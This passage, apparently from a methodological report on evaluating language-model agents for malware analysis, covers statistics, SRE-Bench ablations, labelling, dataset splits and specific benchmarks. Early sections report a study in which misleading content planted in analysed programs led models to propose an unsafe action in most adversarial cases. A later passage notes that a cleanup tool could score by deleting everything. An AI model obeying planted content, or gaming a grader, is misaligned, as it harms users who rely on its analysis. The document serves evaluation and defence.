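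Whether that difference could be due to chance depends on what counts as one independent observation. The 437 pairs are not independent, because they come from at most 30 programs, and an unusually confusing program will confuse several models, on several tasks, in both repeats. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.0 to 6.8 points, and the attack would appear to have a small but real effect.

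Santos-Grueiro therefore treats the program as the independent unit. He uses a clustered bootstrap, which draws programs at random with repeats allowed, keeps all the responses for each, and recalculates the difference. Doing this 10,000 times shows how much the result depends on which programs were in the test. The interval runs from −0.8 to 9.6 points, so the data are compatible with no effect.

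The holdout gave a far clearer result. It tested whether the misleading content could get a model to propose an unsafe action that Santos-Grueiro had specified beforehand. The models proposed that action in 35 of 40 adversarial cases and none of the 40 clean ones. The 95% interval for the difference, again calculated by program, is 75 to 97.5 percentage points. When the prompt presented the file's content as data, separate from the analyst's instructions, the number of unsafe proposals in adversarial cases fell to 15 of 40. The programs and models were the same, so the change in presentation credibly explains the fall.

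In the third study, three real analysis tools supplied the records. In the tool loop, the model could propose an action from a closed list, see the result and then write its report. The misleading content reached the model in all 32 sessions, but neither of the two models tested proposed the unsafe action.

The three results can't be meaningfully combined into one rate, which would be 73 of 552, or 13%, because the studies counted different things. The broad study counted several kinds of misplaced trust across three tasks and two repeats, while the others counted one kind of unsafe proposal, once per program and model. The broad study would also supply 87% of the cases, so the total would mostly reflect how many times Santos-Grueiro chose to run it.

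The results of 35 of 40 and 0 of 32 don't show that tool use makes models safer. The tool loop gave the model structured records, so the 15 of 40 from the holdout is the fairer comparison. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop from 15 of 40 to 0 of 32, but the programs, the available actions and the number of turns all changed at once. To separate these causes, a tester would have to run the same programs in both settings and change one thing at a time. The results do show that a high rate in one synthetic setting need not carry over to another, even with the same two models.

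The models were misled in another part of the third study, where Santos-Grueiro merged the output of the three tools into one view. In all 32 cases, the model's draft cited enough records for a false claim to count as confirmed under a rule that counted each record separately. None of the 48 drafts based on a single tool did so. A summary that quoted only the zero from the tool loop would omit this result.

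Santos-Grueiro states what he did not test: "Malware prevalence, long-horizon memory, unrestricted tools, and open-ended agents remain outside scope." The last two exclusions apply directly to the tool loop, which allowed only a closed list of actions and two turns, so misleading content had few chances to take effect.

### What zero out of 32 rules out

A zero count does not mean a zero rate. If the true rate of unsafe proposals is p and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

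upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 32 sessions contains an unsafe proposal, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate of unsafe sessions is 8.9%. A model that made an unsafe proposal in one session out of twelve would still have about a 6% chance of making none in 32. Dividing 3 by the number of sessions gives a quick estimate of the limit, here 9.4%. Some software instead reports a two-sided 95% interval, which puts 2.5% in each tail and gives an upper limit of 10.9%, so testers should state which interval they used.

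The 32 sessions came from 16 programs, each tested on two models. If a program that fails to mislead one model always fails to mislead the other, the second session adds no information. There are then only 16 observations, and the upper limit rises to 17%. The truth probably lies between these extremes. A common approximation for the effective number of observations is:

effective number = sessions ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

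Here m is the number of sessions per program and r is the correlation between sessions on the same program. With m = 2 and r = 0.5, the 32 sessions provide about as much information as 21 independent sessions, and the upper limit is 13%. But r cannot be estimated when every outcome is the same, so the cautious choice is to report the limit for 16 independent sessions.

The clustered bootstrap does not help here either. Every program in the tool loop had the same outcome, so every redrawn set of programs gives exactly zero, and the interval has no width. The same happened in the test with merged tool output, where Santos-Grueiro reports an interval from 100 to 100 percentage points and explains that every program changed in the same way. That interval overstates the certainty, since by the formula for zero counts, 16 successes in 16 programs are compatible with a true rate as low as 83%.

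Wide confidence limits matter much less when two rates are far apart than when the claim is that something almost never happens. The holdout's 0 of 40 clean cases came from 20 programs, so the true rate for clean builds could be as high as 14%, still far below the 87.5% for adversarial builds. But to put the upper limit below 1%, a tester would need 299 independent programs with no failures, and running 16 programs 19 times each would not be a substitute.

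## Making samples more realistic and measuring the difference

Testers can try to make synthetic programs harder by writing longer ones, protecting them against analysis, or removing names that hint at what the code does. Each change takes expert time, so it helps to know which ones affect the score. To find out, testers can run an *ablation*, in which they change one feature of the samples, keep everything else the same, and record how much the score changes.

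Without an ablation, a drop in the score is hard to explain. Claude Opus 4.7 solved five of David and Gervais's six easier generated puzzles but only two of the six harder ones. The harder puzzles variously contain misleading branches, checks that decrypt themselves at runtime, or Rust or Go code. Since each puzzle also has its own password check, the scores cannot show which of these features caused the drop.

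To find out, a tester needs a matched control for each feature. For several features, the tester can build every combination. Three features with two settings each make eight builds, four with any given feature and four without it, and the other two features are equally common in both groups. The effect of a feature is then a simple difference:

effect = mean score of builds with the feature − mean score of builds without it

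### How SRE-Bench varies its programs

Spence and colleagues used this design for SRE-Bench, which they released in August 2026 and later revised to include newer models. Its 19 private programs average about 16,900 lines. CrackMeBench's generated programs average 36.1 lines, and those in AgentRE-Bench, which tests agents on malware-like programs, average 63.5. SRE-Bench's private programs are therefore roughly 470 and 270 times as long, respectively.

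The programs cover five domains: a network protocol, a game, a compression format, malware and firmware (the software built into a device). The first four domains have four programs each, which are versions of one design in C, C++, Rust and Go. Spence and colleagues compiled each of these 16 programs in eight unprotected builds, covering every combination of three choices:

- Compiler optimisation rearranges code to run faster, which makes it look less like what the programmer wrote.
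- Stripping removes symbols, the names of functions and variables that a compiler can leave in the file.
- Static linking copies library code into the program, so an analyst has to separate it from the author's own code.

They then made eight protected builds of each program using a collection of 44 protection mechanisms, which encrypt parts of the program, detect debuggers or fetch decryption keys from a server. This gives 256 builds, and the three firmware programs add two each, making 262 instances. A script grades six tasks for each instance, 1,572 in all.

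The 262 instances are far from independent, because they come from only five programs. A model that misunderstands the game's logic may fail on all 64 builds of the game. The instances give good evidence about what stripping or protection does to these five programs, but much weaker evidence about how a model would do on another program.

The malware is an inert Linux implant that imitates six kinds of malicious behaviour, including ransomware and cryptomining. It changes files only inside the sandbox and never contacts an outside machine. The agent has to write a cleanup tool, and earns a point for each behaviour if the tool removes the traces, stops the behaviour from returning and leaves harmless files alone. Spence and colleagues added the last condition after an audit for shortcuts showed that a tool could score by deleting everything.

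### Protection, symbols and optimisation

Protection had by far the largest effect on most models. The builds compared here differ only in protection; all are optimised, stripped and statically linked. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean score fell from 4.69 out of 6 on unprotected builds to 2.50 on protected ones, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in this comparison, lost only 0.10 points, although each point cost about 1.5 times as much on protected builds.

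Protection lowered scores on malware by much more than the average drop of 2.19 points. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), the public leaderboard, gives GPT-5.6 Sol's score on individual builds. The model averaged 4.0 on the four unprotected malware builds used for this comparison and 0.47 on the 32 protected ones, with zero on 27 of them. On the Go version of the network protocol, however, it got full marks on seven of the eight protected builds.

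Some of the eight protection presets differ in a single mechanism, so they form a smaller ablation. The simplest preset decrypts the whole program when it starts, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.19 on it. Decrypting each part only when needed lowered the score to 2.06. Adding continuous checks for an observer to the simplest preset lowered the score only to 3.07. Each figure comes from 15 or 16 runs, so the difference between 3.19 and 3.07 may be chance. The comparison still suggests that labelling a test set "packed" leaves out much of what determines its difficulty. Spence and colleagues also tried a harmless deterrent aimed at AI analysts. The capable models recognised it as inert in a single reasoning step, and in one configuration it helped them find the protected code.

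Stripping symbols affected weak models most. It lowered the scores of the four weakest by 50–71% and those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 by 10–15%, while GPT-6 Astra's score barely changed (5.39 compared with 5.36). Spence and colleagues infer that weaker models depend more on names to understand a program. A test on unstripped programs can therefore make a weak model look closer to a strong one than it would be on real malware, whose authors have good reason to remove the names.

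Optimisation and static linking hardly affected the four strongest models, although Spence and colleagues regard both as major obstacles for human analysts. Weaker models lost 17–41% of their score to optimisation. Columbia DAPLab's *SRE-Bench*, a summary of the first version, interprets the small effect as a sign that agents match patterns instead of reasoning about what the code means. The effect doesn't establish this, because optimisation changes how code looks but preserves what it does, so an analyst who understood the program's behaviour would also be fairly insensitive to it. Good decompilers may also remove much of the difference. Comparing agents directly with people would help separate these explanations, and *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) has agents and human reverse engineers analyse the same binaries under a common scoring guide.

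### Program size and familiarity

A second experiment tested whether it was necessary to write large, private programs. Spence and colleagues gave two models three compression programs, each in the same eight unprotected builds. The programs were a new one of about 1,100 lines, a widely used public encoder in which they had changed about 200 lines, and SRE-Bench's own compressor, which is large and private.

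| Program | Model | Mean score out of 6 | Builds fully solved | Cost per build | Minutes per build |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small, private | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.00 | 8 of 8 | $0.90 | 4.5 |
| Small, private | GPT-5.5 | 6.00 | 8 of 8 | $1.60 | 7.0 |
| Public, slightly modified | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.00 | 8 of 8 | $2.19 | 9.9 |
| Public, slightly modified | GPT-5.5 | 6.00 | 8 of 8 | $2.78 | 10.8 |
| Large, private | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.62 | 7 of 8 | $31.45 | 94.6 |
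| Large, private | GPT-5.5 | 3.75 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 | 97.4 |

The models' results differed clearly only on the large private program. Both models solved the small private program in minutes, so keeping a program private was not enough to make it hard. The modified public encoder was nearly as easy as the small private program, which supports the view that models can recognise a familiar program and skip much of the analysis.

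Cost is a more sensitive measure than score here, because four of the six scores are perfect. GPT-5.6 Sol's score differs by only 0.38 points between the public encoder and the large private program, but running it on the private program cost 14 times as much. A tester who recorded only scores would conclude that familiarity barely affects the stronger model's performance.

One weakness of the experiment is that the programs differ in more than size and familiarity. SRE-Bench's compressor combines six modified compression algorithms with its own error correction, so it may be more intricate than the public encoder. To isolate familiarity, a tester would need a private program with the same size and structure as the public one, which would be hard to write without making it recognisable. The experiment also uses only one program of each kind, and eight builds of it do not show whether another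 program would give the same result.

### Budget, safeguards and missing runs

Scores on the same programs can differ greatly when the test conditions change. In SRE-Bench's public setting, Spence and colleagues ran all models in one simple scaffold, left each company's cybersecurity safeguards on, and stopped each run after 500 steps or six hours. In the unrestricted setting, the models ran in their makers' coding agents, without those safeguards or limits.

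| How the score is calculated | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Public setting, gradable runs only | 31.5% (80 of 254) | 82.3% (149 of 181) |
| Public setting, missing runs count as failures | 30.5% (80 of 262) | 56.9% (149 of 262) |
| Unrestricted setting, one attempt | 55.8% | 88.0% |
| Unrestricted setting, at least one success in four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

All four rows give the share of instances on which a model completed all six tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports the unrestricted results, but its figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, 55.9%, differs from the one in the table, presumably because of rounding.

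GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 31.5% to about 56% has several possible causes, because the scaffold, safeguards and limits all changed together. Missing runs explain little of the rise, since the model's public score would have been 33.6% even if it had solved all eight of its ungradable instances. The limits on steps and time may not explain much either, since its average run took 196 steps and 88 minutes. The scaffold is therefore a likely cause, but only an ablation of the test conditions could confirm this.

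For GPT-6 Astra, missing runs matter much more. It often refused on safety grounds, and Spence and colleagues could grade none of its public runs on the game or the firmware. The game was its weakest domain in the unrestricted setting, with 68% of attempts fully successful. Its public score of 82.3% therefore leaves out the programs on which it performed worst. Vals AI counts unfinished instances as zero, the rule used in the second row of the table. Both rules are valid, but they support different claims. An analyst limited to the public model needs to know that refusals would leave much of the work undone, while someone assessing the model's abilities without safeguards needs the unrestricted score.

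Safeguards can affect a test even when the model doesn't refuse. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, independent testers of the earlier Claude Fable 5 found that a weaker model answered some of their prompts in its place. Such a run still gets a grade, so counting refusals would not reveal the substitution.

Safeguards and limits can change the result of an ablation. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In the public setting, software protection reduced Fable's score to almost zero. In the unrestricted setting, Mythos fully solved 53.9% of unprotected instances and about 52% of protected ones. The two comparisons use different measures and slightly different sets of unprotected builds, but these differences are very unlikely to explain such a large contrast. Fable's apparent weakness against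 protected software was largely an effect of how the testers ran the model.

Smaller choices matter too:

- **Reasoning effort.** This setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Raising it from medium to maximum took GPT-5.6 Sol from 5.8% to 55.8% in the unrestricted setting, with about eight times as much output.
- **Instructions.** One added sentence about how the malware cleanup is graded raised Claude Opus 5.5 from 76.3% to 82.1% overall. If it affected only the 64 malware instances, their success rate rose by about 24 percentage points.
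- **Turn limits.** On a separate test of exploiting recent browser flaws, OpenAI reports 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol under a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits.

Scores in a table are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same conditions. OpenAI lists Claude Opus 5 at 12.5% on SRE-Bench, next to 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 12.5% matches Opus 5's result in the public setting, but the 55.9% comes from the unrestricted setting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.5% in the public setting.

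### Why success in one of four attempts overstates usefulness

GPT-6 Astra's 99.2% at pass@4 means that at least one of four attempts succeeded on 260 of the 262 instances. All four succeeded on 191 of these, and only some did on the other 69. A private grader identified the successful attempts, but an analyst with an unknown program would not have one. An analyst who picked one attempt at random would be right 88.0% of the time, the same as with a single attempt. Gaining the other 11 points would require telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and Spence and colleagues did not test whether the model can do that.

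How much this matters depends on the task. If the answer is a password, the analyst can try all four answers. If the answer is a cleanup tool, the analyst can test each one on a copy of the infected machine, but may not know every trace the tool should have removed. For a verdict of malicious or benign, pass@4 is almost meaningless, because a coin toss gives the right label at least once in four attempts about 94% of the time.

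Repeated attempts also help less than one would expect from the single-attempt rate, because they tend to fail on the same programs. If every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 55.8% chance of success, its pass@4 would be 1 − 0.442⁴, or about 96%. The actual figure was 68.7%. Testers should therefore measure pass@4 directly rather than calculate it from pass@1.

The label "pass@3" can be ambiguous. David and Gervais use it for up to three submissions within one run, not three separate runs. In their test, every model's pass@3 equalled its pass@1, so the extra submissions made no difference.

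### What happened in vulnerability detection

Researchers who test models on finding vulnerabilities in source code met the same problem earlier. Many used the Juliet Test Suite, whose small programs follow templates. According to *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Juliet's C and C++ part contains 64,295 cases, each with a flawed function and a repaired one. The samples in that study average 38.5 lines and come from Juliet's simplest variant, in which a single file contains everything needed to see the flaw.

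PrimeVul, a later dataset, takes its vulnerabilities from real software projects. Korda and Evron cite the work on it as evidence that models do substantially worse on realistic code. They report that accuracy is on average 10.5% higher on synthetic sets such as Juliet than on real-world sets. That figure is now historical and should not be used to correct the scores of current models. Labeling errors in the real-world data may also account for some of the gap. Korda and Evron cite another study that found that 20–71% of the labels in commonly used vulnerability datasets were inaccurate. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, even a perfect detector would score only 80%.

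The more recent *VulnScout-C* (2026) gives further reason for caution about Juliet, although it does not measure the same gap again. It describes a small detector that scored an F1 of 0.12 on a separate test of 250 programs after its first, Juliet-based stage of training, and 0.854 after further training on several other sources. The early version missed nearly all the flaws. The final score is less impressive than the increase suggests, because 150 of the 250 programs are vulnerable and a detector that flagged every program would score 0.75. However, the result concerns what a model learns from Juliet, and is weak evidence of how well a Juliet score predicts the performance of a large general model.

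The strongest 2026 evidence on real code comes from *ChainVul*, a test that Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) built from 1,000 publicly reported vulnerabilities. They argue that current systems often get top scores on hand-made tests, which makes those tests unable to separate good systems from better ones. Real flaws are also spread across more code than Juliet's. In about 60% of the samples, understanding the flaw required code beyond what the developers changed to fix it. Supplying that code raised the models' F1 scores on those samples by 7.5 to 13 points.

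Agents that could search the whole project mostly found the relevant code. Even when they missed a flaw, they had looked at 87% of the statements essential to it, compared with 96% when they succeeded. They apparently struggled mainly to reason about the code once they had found it, a difficulty that a test on 38-line programs would barely measure.

A test that uses real code can still produce unreliable scores. One common grading rule gives credit for any report of a vulnerability in a flawed program, even if the report describes the wrong one. Sun and colleagues checked this rule on 400 reports and found that its grades matched human judgement only 35–58% of the time, depending on the model. A stricter method, which compared each report with the cause of the flaw, matched 66–78% of the time. A careful synthetic test could easily be more informative than a test on real code graded with the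 looser rule.

Juliet also remains useful for ablations. *Beyond True or False* (2026) uses 100 of its programs to test whether renaming variables and inserting code that never runs disrupts models' reasoning. Such changes are hard to automate in real projects without altering the flaw. The study treats Juliet as a lower bound, on the grounds that a model misled by small changes to simple programs should be trusted even less on complex ones. However, a model that handles the simple programs correctly may still fail on complex ones.

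### What careful construction can replace

SRE-Bench shows that testers can make synthetic programs large, protected and unfamiliar to the model and still know the right answers. Such programs are better than real malware for studying what causes a model's results, because nobody can obtain an attacker's program in 16 otherwise identical builds, and few testers could be sure that a model had never seen it.

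But synthetic samples can contain only the features their builders think of. SRE-Bench's implant has only the six behaviours its designers chose, and its protection works only on Linux. The task begins after someone has decided that the program needs cleaning up, so the score doesn't measure false alarms on clean software. The programs are also smaller than the largest real systems, which can run to millions of lines.

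Adding more programs would help, but slowly. The five designs took 5,000 hours of expert work, or about 1,000 hours each, including the protection and grading software. Vals AI cites about 732,000 new malicious samples a day. No team could write enough programs by hand to represent them, and even a large collection would reflect its authors' ideas of what malware looks like.

Spence and colleagues keep the binaries private and run other people's models on request, so outside malware analysts cannot check how closely the implant resembles the malware they see at work.

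A more realistic synthetic test may still understate or overstate how well a model handles real malware. SRE-Bench may understate performance on malware from a known family, because it is designed to remove the familiarity that would help. It may overstate performance on an attacker's newest tool, which uses tricks the benchmark's designers did not anticipate. Finding out which error is larger requires real samples with reliable labels.

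## Testing on real malware

The main reason to test on real malware is that it contains tricks no test designer thought of. But testers lose the known answers and matched builds that synthetic samples provide, and they have to get the files, labels and dates from other people. Each of these steps can raise or lower the score.

### Choosing the files

No source offers a random sample of the world's malware. MalwareBazaar, a public repository, contains files that researchers chose to share, and a security company's review queue contains files that its automatic filters could not classify. A tester should pick the source closest to the target setting and track any files lost during the process.

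Many real malware samples drop out of tests for technical reasons. For *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (2026), Chawla and Prasad decompiled Windows programs and asked models whether the resulting code was malware. One 187 KB backdoor became about 2.5 MB of text, and many files exceeded the models' input limits. They could use only about 240 of 428 malicious files from 2017 with most of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro could take longer inputs, so its recall was measured on 355 malicious files and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 240, which means the two scores aren't directly comparable.

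*MalCVE* (2025) used 3,839 files, chosen at random from a collection of 173,886 until the budget ran out. The random selection did not bias the sample, but the study included only files that a decompiler could handle, which probably excluded much of the best-protected malware.

The share of files lost can also differ between the malicious and benign parts of a test. For *Trident* (2026), Saul, Chia and colleagues looked up sandbox reports for BODMAS, a public set of Windows files from 2019 and 2020. They obtained usable reports for 87% of the malicious files but only 53% of the benign ones, and the benign files with reports may well differ from those without.

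Testers can at least publish how many files they collected, how many their tools could open and how many the model received. Scores from different studies are hard to compare without those counts and a common set of files. *EXE-Bench* (2026) describes this problem in a decade of Windows malware detectors, whose developers took files from different sources and divided them in different ways.

### Establishing the labels

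The usual shortcut for labeling files is VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many antivirus engines. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi et al., 2018), a study of Android malware detectors, labeled an app benign if no engine flagged it and malicious if at least four did. It left out the apps in between, about 13% of the collection it drew on. Excluding them makes the labels more reliable but also makes the test easier, because files that engines disagree on are likely to be harder to classify.

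A test that copies its labels from antivirus engines measures agreement with those engines. If 50 of 1,000 files are malware that no engine detects yet, the test labels them benign. It then counts 50 false alarms against a model that detects all 50, and gives a perfect score to a model that repeats the engines' verdicts.

In G DATA's *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026), an analyst with 11 years' experience reports that models with access to VirusTotal results based their verdicts mostly on those results. This doesn't help an analyst who has to examine files on which scanners failed. Telling the models to ignore the results only partly solved the problem, because their verdicts were often wrong for other reasons. Saul and colleagues took the safer approach of deleting verdicts, tags and signature matches from the sandbox reports before giving them to the model.

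Antivirus verdicts also change. Pendlebury and colleagues cite earlier work in which verdicts became stable after about a year. Testers of language models want files too new to be in the training data, but the verdicts on those files may still change. They can run the model on new files, store its answers and label the files a year later, though by then few people may still use that model.

The alternative is expert review, which is slow and can also be wrong. Mike Walker of Microsoft told Help Net Security of several cases in which Project Ire, Microsoft's malware-analysis agent, contradicted a human expert and turned out to be right. A second expert should therefore review disagreements without knowing which verdict came from the model. That expert should also review some files where the model and the label agree, because correcting only the disagreements can raise the model's score but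 never lower it.

Labels that a language model wrote deserve the most suspicion. In a bachelor's thesis, *LLM-driven Malware Analysis across Code Representations*, Folkertsma (2026) examined part of the public dataset SBAN. The source code was missing from 20.5% of the samples, yet a model had still written "evidence" about it. Folkertsma then had another model audit 1,000 of the remaining labels, and it rejected about 59%. The 59% figure is weak evidence because the auditing model was small and may have missed malicious code.

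### Removing near-duplicates

An attacker can make small changes to a malicious program to produce a family of variants. Removing files with identical hashes leaves these variants in the test. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared code instead in their study of Android malware, *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?*, and removed an app if all its code files matched another app's. They kept apps that shared only some files, so their 230 malicious apps come from 56 families.

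Removing too many variants from a test set can also skew the results. Variants of common families make up a large part of many real streams, so a test with one file per family would understate how well a model handles them. But for a claim about unfamiliar malware, 40 variants of one family provide little more evidence than one.

A tester can keep the variants without counting them as independent. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole malware families and whole groups of benign software. This is the clustered bootstrap that Santos-Grueiro used, with families in place of programs. Similarly, *CT0* (2026), which tests small security models, keeps all questions about one malware report together in either the development data or the test data.

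### Splitting by date

A detector in use has to judge files that appeared after its developers trained it. Many researchers had nevertheless mixed old and new files and divided them at random, so that a detector could train on one variant of a family and meet its siblings in the test. Pendlebury and colleagues measured how much this inflated the scores. They used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and set three rules:

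1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. Malicious and benign files must come from the same period, or the detector may learn to recognise the age of an app.
3. The share of malware in the test must match the share in the wild, which they estimated at about 10% for Android.

The table gives F1 scores for two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. In each row, the share of malware is the same in training and testing.

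| How the apps were divided | Share of malware | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At random | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| At random | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

In settings like those of the original papers, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.97. Under realistic conditions, DREBIN fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid to 0.32, which reversed their ranking. The third row is misleading because 90% of the apps are malware. The detectors seem to get hardly any worse over time there, but a detector that flagged every app would score 0.95.

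To compare how detectors age, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate the *area under time* from scores in successive periods, here months:

AUT = (1 ÷ (N − 1)) × sum over k from 1 to N − 1 of (score in month k + score in month k + 1) ÷ 2

N is the number of months tested. A detector that scored perfectly every month would have an AUT of 1. Using F1 over 24 months, a third detector, based on deep learning, had an AUT of 0.64, compared with 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. DREBIN did better than the deep learning detector in the first few months.

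These historical numbers come from small classifiers trained on labelled Android apps, so they can't be used to correct a language model's score. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) expanded the dataset to 259,230 apps over five years and found less drift in Windows and PDF files than in Android apps. Saul and colleagues also found a much smaller loss on the Windows files in BODMAS, where a conventional classifier's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 after about a year.

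The rule about time still matters for language models, but a tester can apply it only by using samples from after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. Saul and colleagues could not do this, because BODMAS is several years older than Gemini 3 Pro, the model they used. Working from sandbox reports, the model flagged 96.2% of 500 malicious files and 8.8% of 500 benign ones. The researchers gave it no web access, and they read several dozen responses and found no sign that it had memorised a label. It recognised one installer from its welcome message, but a human analyst would do the same.

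Testers can also check directly for memorised answers. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tests models on questions about BOTS v1, an old public security exercise, without giving them the tools or the data. For malware, a tester could give a model only a file's hash and ask which family the file belongs to. A correct answer is strong evidence of memorisation, but the file may have been in the training data even if the answer is wrong.

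For famous samples, the date of the published analysis matters as much as the date of the file. SentinelLABS, a security research group, built an eight-stage test around fast16, a Windows sabotage program from 2005 whose analysis appeared only in April 2026. *Nuclear-Sabotage Malware Benchmark Trips Up Most Frontier AI Models* reports that at first only GPT-5.6 Sol completed the test. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026) reports that two of six model families had completed it by September. If a model's training data extend past April, they could include the solution. The G DATA analyst took a similar risk by testing models on malware the analyst had already written reports about, which made the models' answers easy to check.

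Comparing results on old and new files can help detect contamination, but the differences can be hard to interpret. In Chawla and Prasad's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 74% of the malicious files from 2017 and 59% of those from 2025, with a false-positive rate of 14% both times. Memorization of the older files might explain the difference, but the newer set may instead have been harder, since its malware came from 49 families while the older malware consisted entirely of backdoors. Precision rose from 84% to 95% even though the model found a smaller share of the newer malware, because malicious files made up about half of the first set and four-fifths of the second.

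Once the files and labels in a test set built this way are public, they can enter the training data of later models, so testers have to keep collecting new files. Testers also need to fix their own settings before the main test. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* chooses thresholds and other settings using development files, runs the main test once, and then checks the results on files from another source and period.

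### Choosing benign files

A test can easily produce a low false-positive rate if its harmless programs look nothing like malware. Chawla and Prasad avoided this in their 2025 set by choosing drivers and other low-level utilities, which work closely with the operating system, much as malware does. However, they used only 28, and four false alarms in 28 files are compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 4% to 33%.

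How difficult the benign files should be depends on the model's job. A filter that checks every incoming file should be tested on ordinary software in its usual variety, and an agent that reviews other tools' alarms should be tested on benign files that caused false alarms. Zheng and colleagues wanted to test the second job, but in place of real false alarms they used 25 recently released benign apps that no detector had flagged.

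The apps' dates are another problem. All the benign apps appeared after July 2024, whereas most of the malware came from an older collection, so a model could get some answers right by recognising newer apps. The second TESSERACT rule is meant to prevent this shortcut. When Zheng and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each app's version, signing details and similar information, the share of benign apps it correctly identified rose from 48% to 83%. Signing details are legitimate evidence, but the experiment cannot show whether the model used them or the app's age.

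Legitimate software that behaves unusually is a good source of difficult cases. Saul and colleagues describe a signed, harmless program that Gemini called malware partly because it changed the computer's proxy settings. A detection rule they built from this behaviour matched 158 of 7,006 benign files (2.3%). The behaviour is rare enough to look suspicious in a single file but too common in benign files to trigger an automatic alarm.

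### Keeping the files contained

Chawla and Prasad kept their malware in an encrypted store with restricted access and analysed it on virtual machines without direct internet access. They restored each machine to a clean state after every experiment, wiped leftover files and kept a log of who had used what.

An agent makes malware harder to contain, because the agent usually needs internet access to reach its model, while the malware must have none. The G DATA analyst used two virtual machines on an old laptop kept separate from the main computer. The agent ran on one, which was online and meant for reading files without running them. The malware ran on the other, which had only an internal connection to the first.

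If the agent can search freely from the online machine, it can look up the file's hash and find the answer. A tester therefore needs to let the machine connect only to the model's own service, both to keep the score valid and for safety.

Isolation can also change the malware's behaviour. Some programs stop when they detect a sandbox, and others crash in it. Saul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the malware their behaviour-based rules missed had sparse sandbox reports. These misses are failures of the whole detection system, but a better model given the same sparse reports would not necessarily detect more of the malware.

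### Project Ire's two tests

Microsoft tested Project Ire on two sets of real files and published the results in August 2025.

| | Public Windows drivers | Files that automated systems left unresolved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 4% |

The malicious drivers in the first set came from Living off the Land Drivers, a public database of drivers that attackers use to bypass security controls, and the benign ones came from Windows Update. The second set consisted of nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's other automated tools could classify and were waiting for expert reverse engineers. All of these files were newer than the language models' training cutoff.

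Recall fell from 0.83 to 0.26 because the mix of cases changed, not because the test moved from synthetic to real samples. Both sets contained real files, but these differed in type, source, age and, above all, difficulty. The second set excluded all the malware that Microsoft's other tools could already recognise, so the agent's recall on all incoming malware would probably have been higher. The driver result may be too favourable, because the models could have read about the drivers in a public database.

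Microsoft did not give the number of malicious files, but the three rates imply that roughly half of each set was malicious. Precision would be far lower in a stream where malware is rare. If 55% of the 4,000 files were malicious and the agent gave a verdict on each, it flagged about 640 files and passed about 3,360, of which some 1,600 were malware. The agent's malicious verdicts were therefore useful, but its benign verdicts were right only about half the time.

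Microsoft appears to have published no newer accuracy figures. Its *Project Ire* page repeats the precision and recall from the driver test but omits the results of the harder test. Both sets of results are more than a year old and are weak evidence of what an agent built on current models could do.

### CyberSOCEval's exam questions

CyberSOCEval, published in September 2025, bases its 609 questions on sandbox reports of real malware. Deason and colleagues chose samples that were common in the wild, including ransomware and password stealers, and ran them on 32-bit Windows 7. Early coverage, including in Cyber Security News, reported that models scored about 15–28%. Microsoft researchers then found a bug in the benchmark's code, and the corrected scores are 23–34%.

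These scores are not as bad as they look, because the scoring gives no partial credit. Random guessing would get only about 0.6% of the questions right. On a question with seven options, a model with an independent 85% chance of judging each option correctly would get full credit only 32% of the time.

The newest scores, from *CT0* (October 2026), range from about 17% to 26% on 478 of the questions. They come from small models, so they don't show that progress has stopped. No leading model of 2026 seems to have a published score, and even GPT-5 came out too late for the original study. The length of the reports may partly explain the lack of scores. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) omits the malware questions because full prompts run to 128,000 tokens and its models had trained on at most 8,000 at a time.

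Deason and colleagues found that shortening the reports hardly affected the scores. The questions may therefore depend on a small part of each report, and finding that part is much of the work in an investigation.

The multiple-choice options also suggest what to look for, and the model never has to choose a tool, decide when it has enough evidence or write a report. All the logs come from malware, so the test cannot measure false alarms. SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* calls the result "Defender Tasks Turned into Exams". Deason and colleagues offer the scores as a way to compare models and warn against reading them as predictions of accuracy in use. The comparison may favour Meta's Llama models, since Llama models drafted the questions.

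### Beyond a correct verdict

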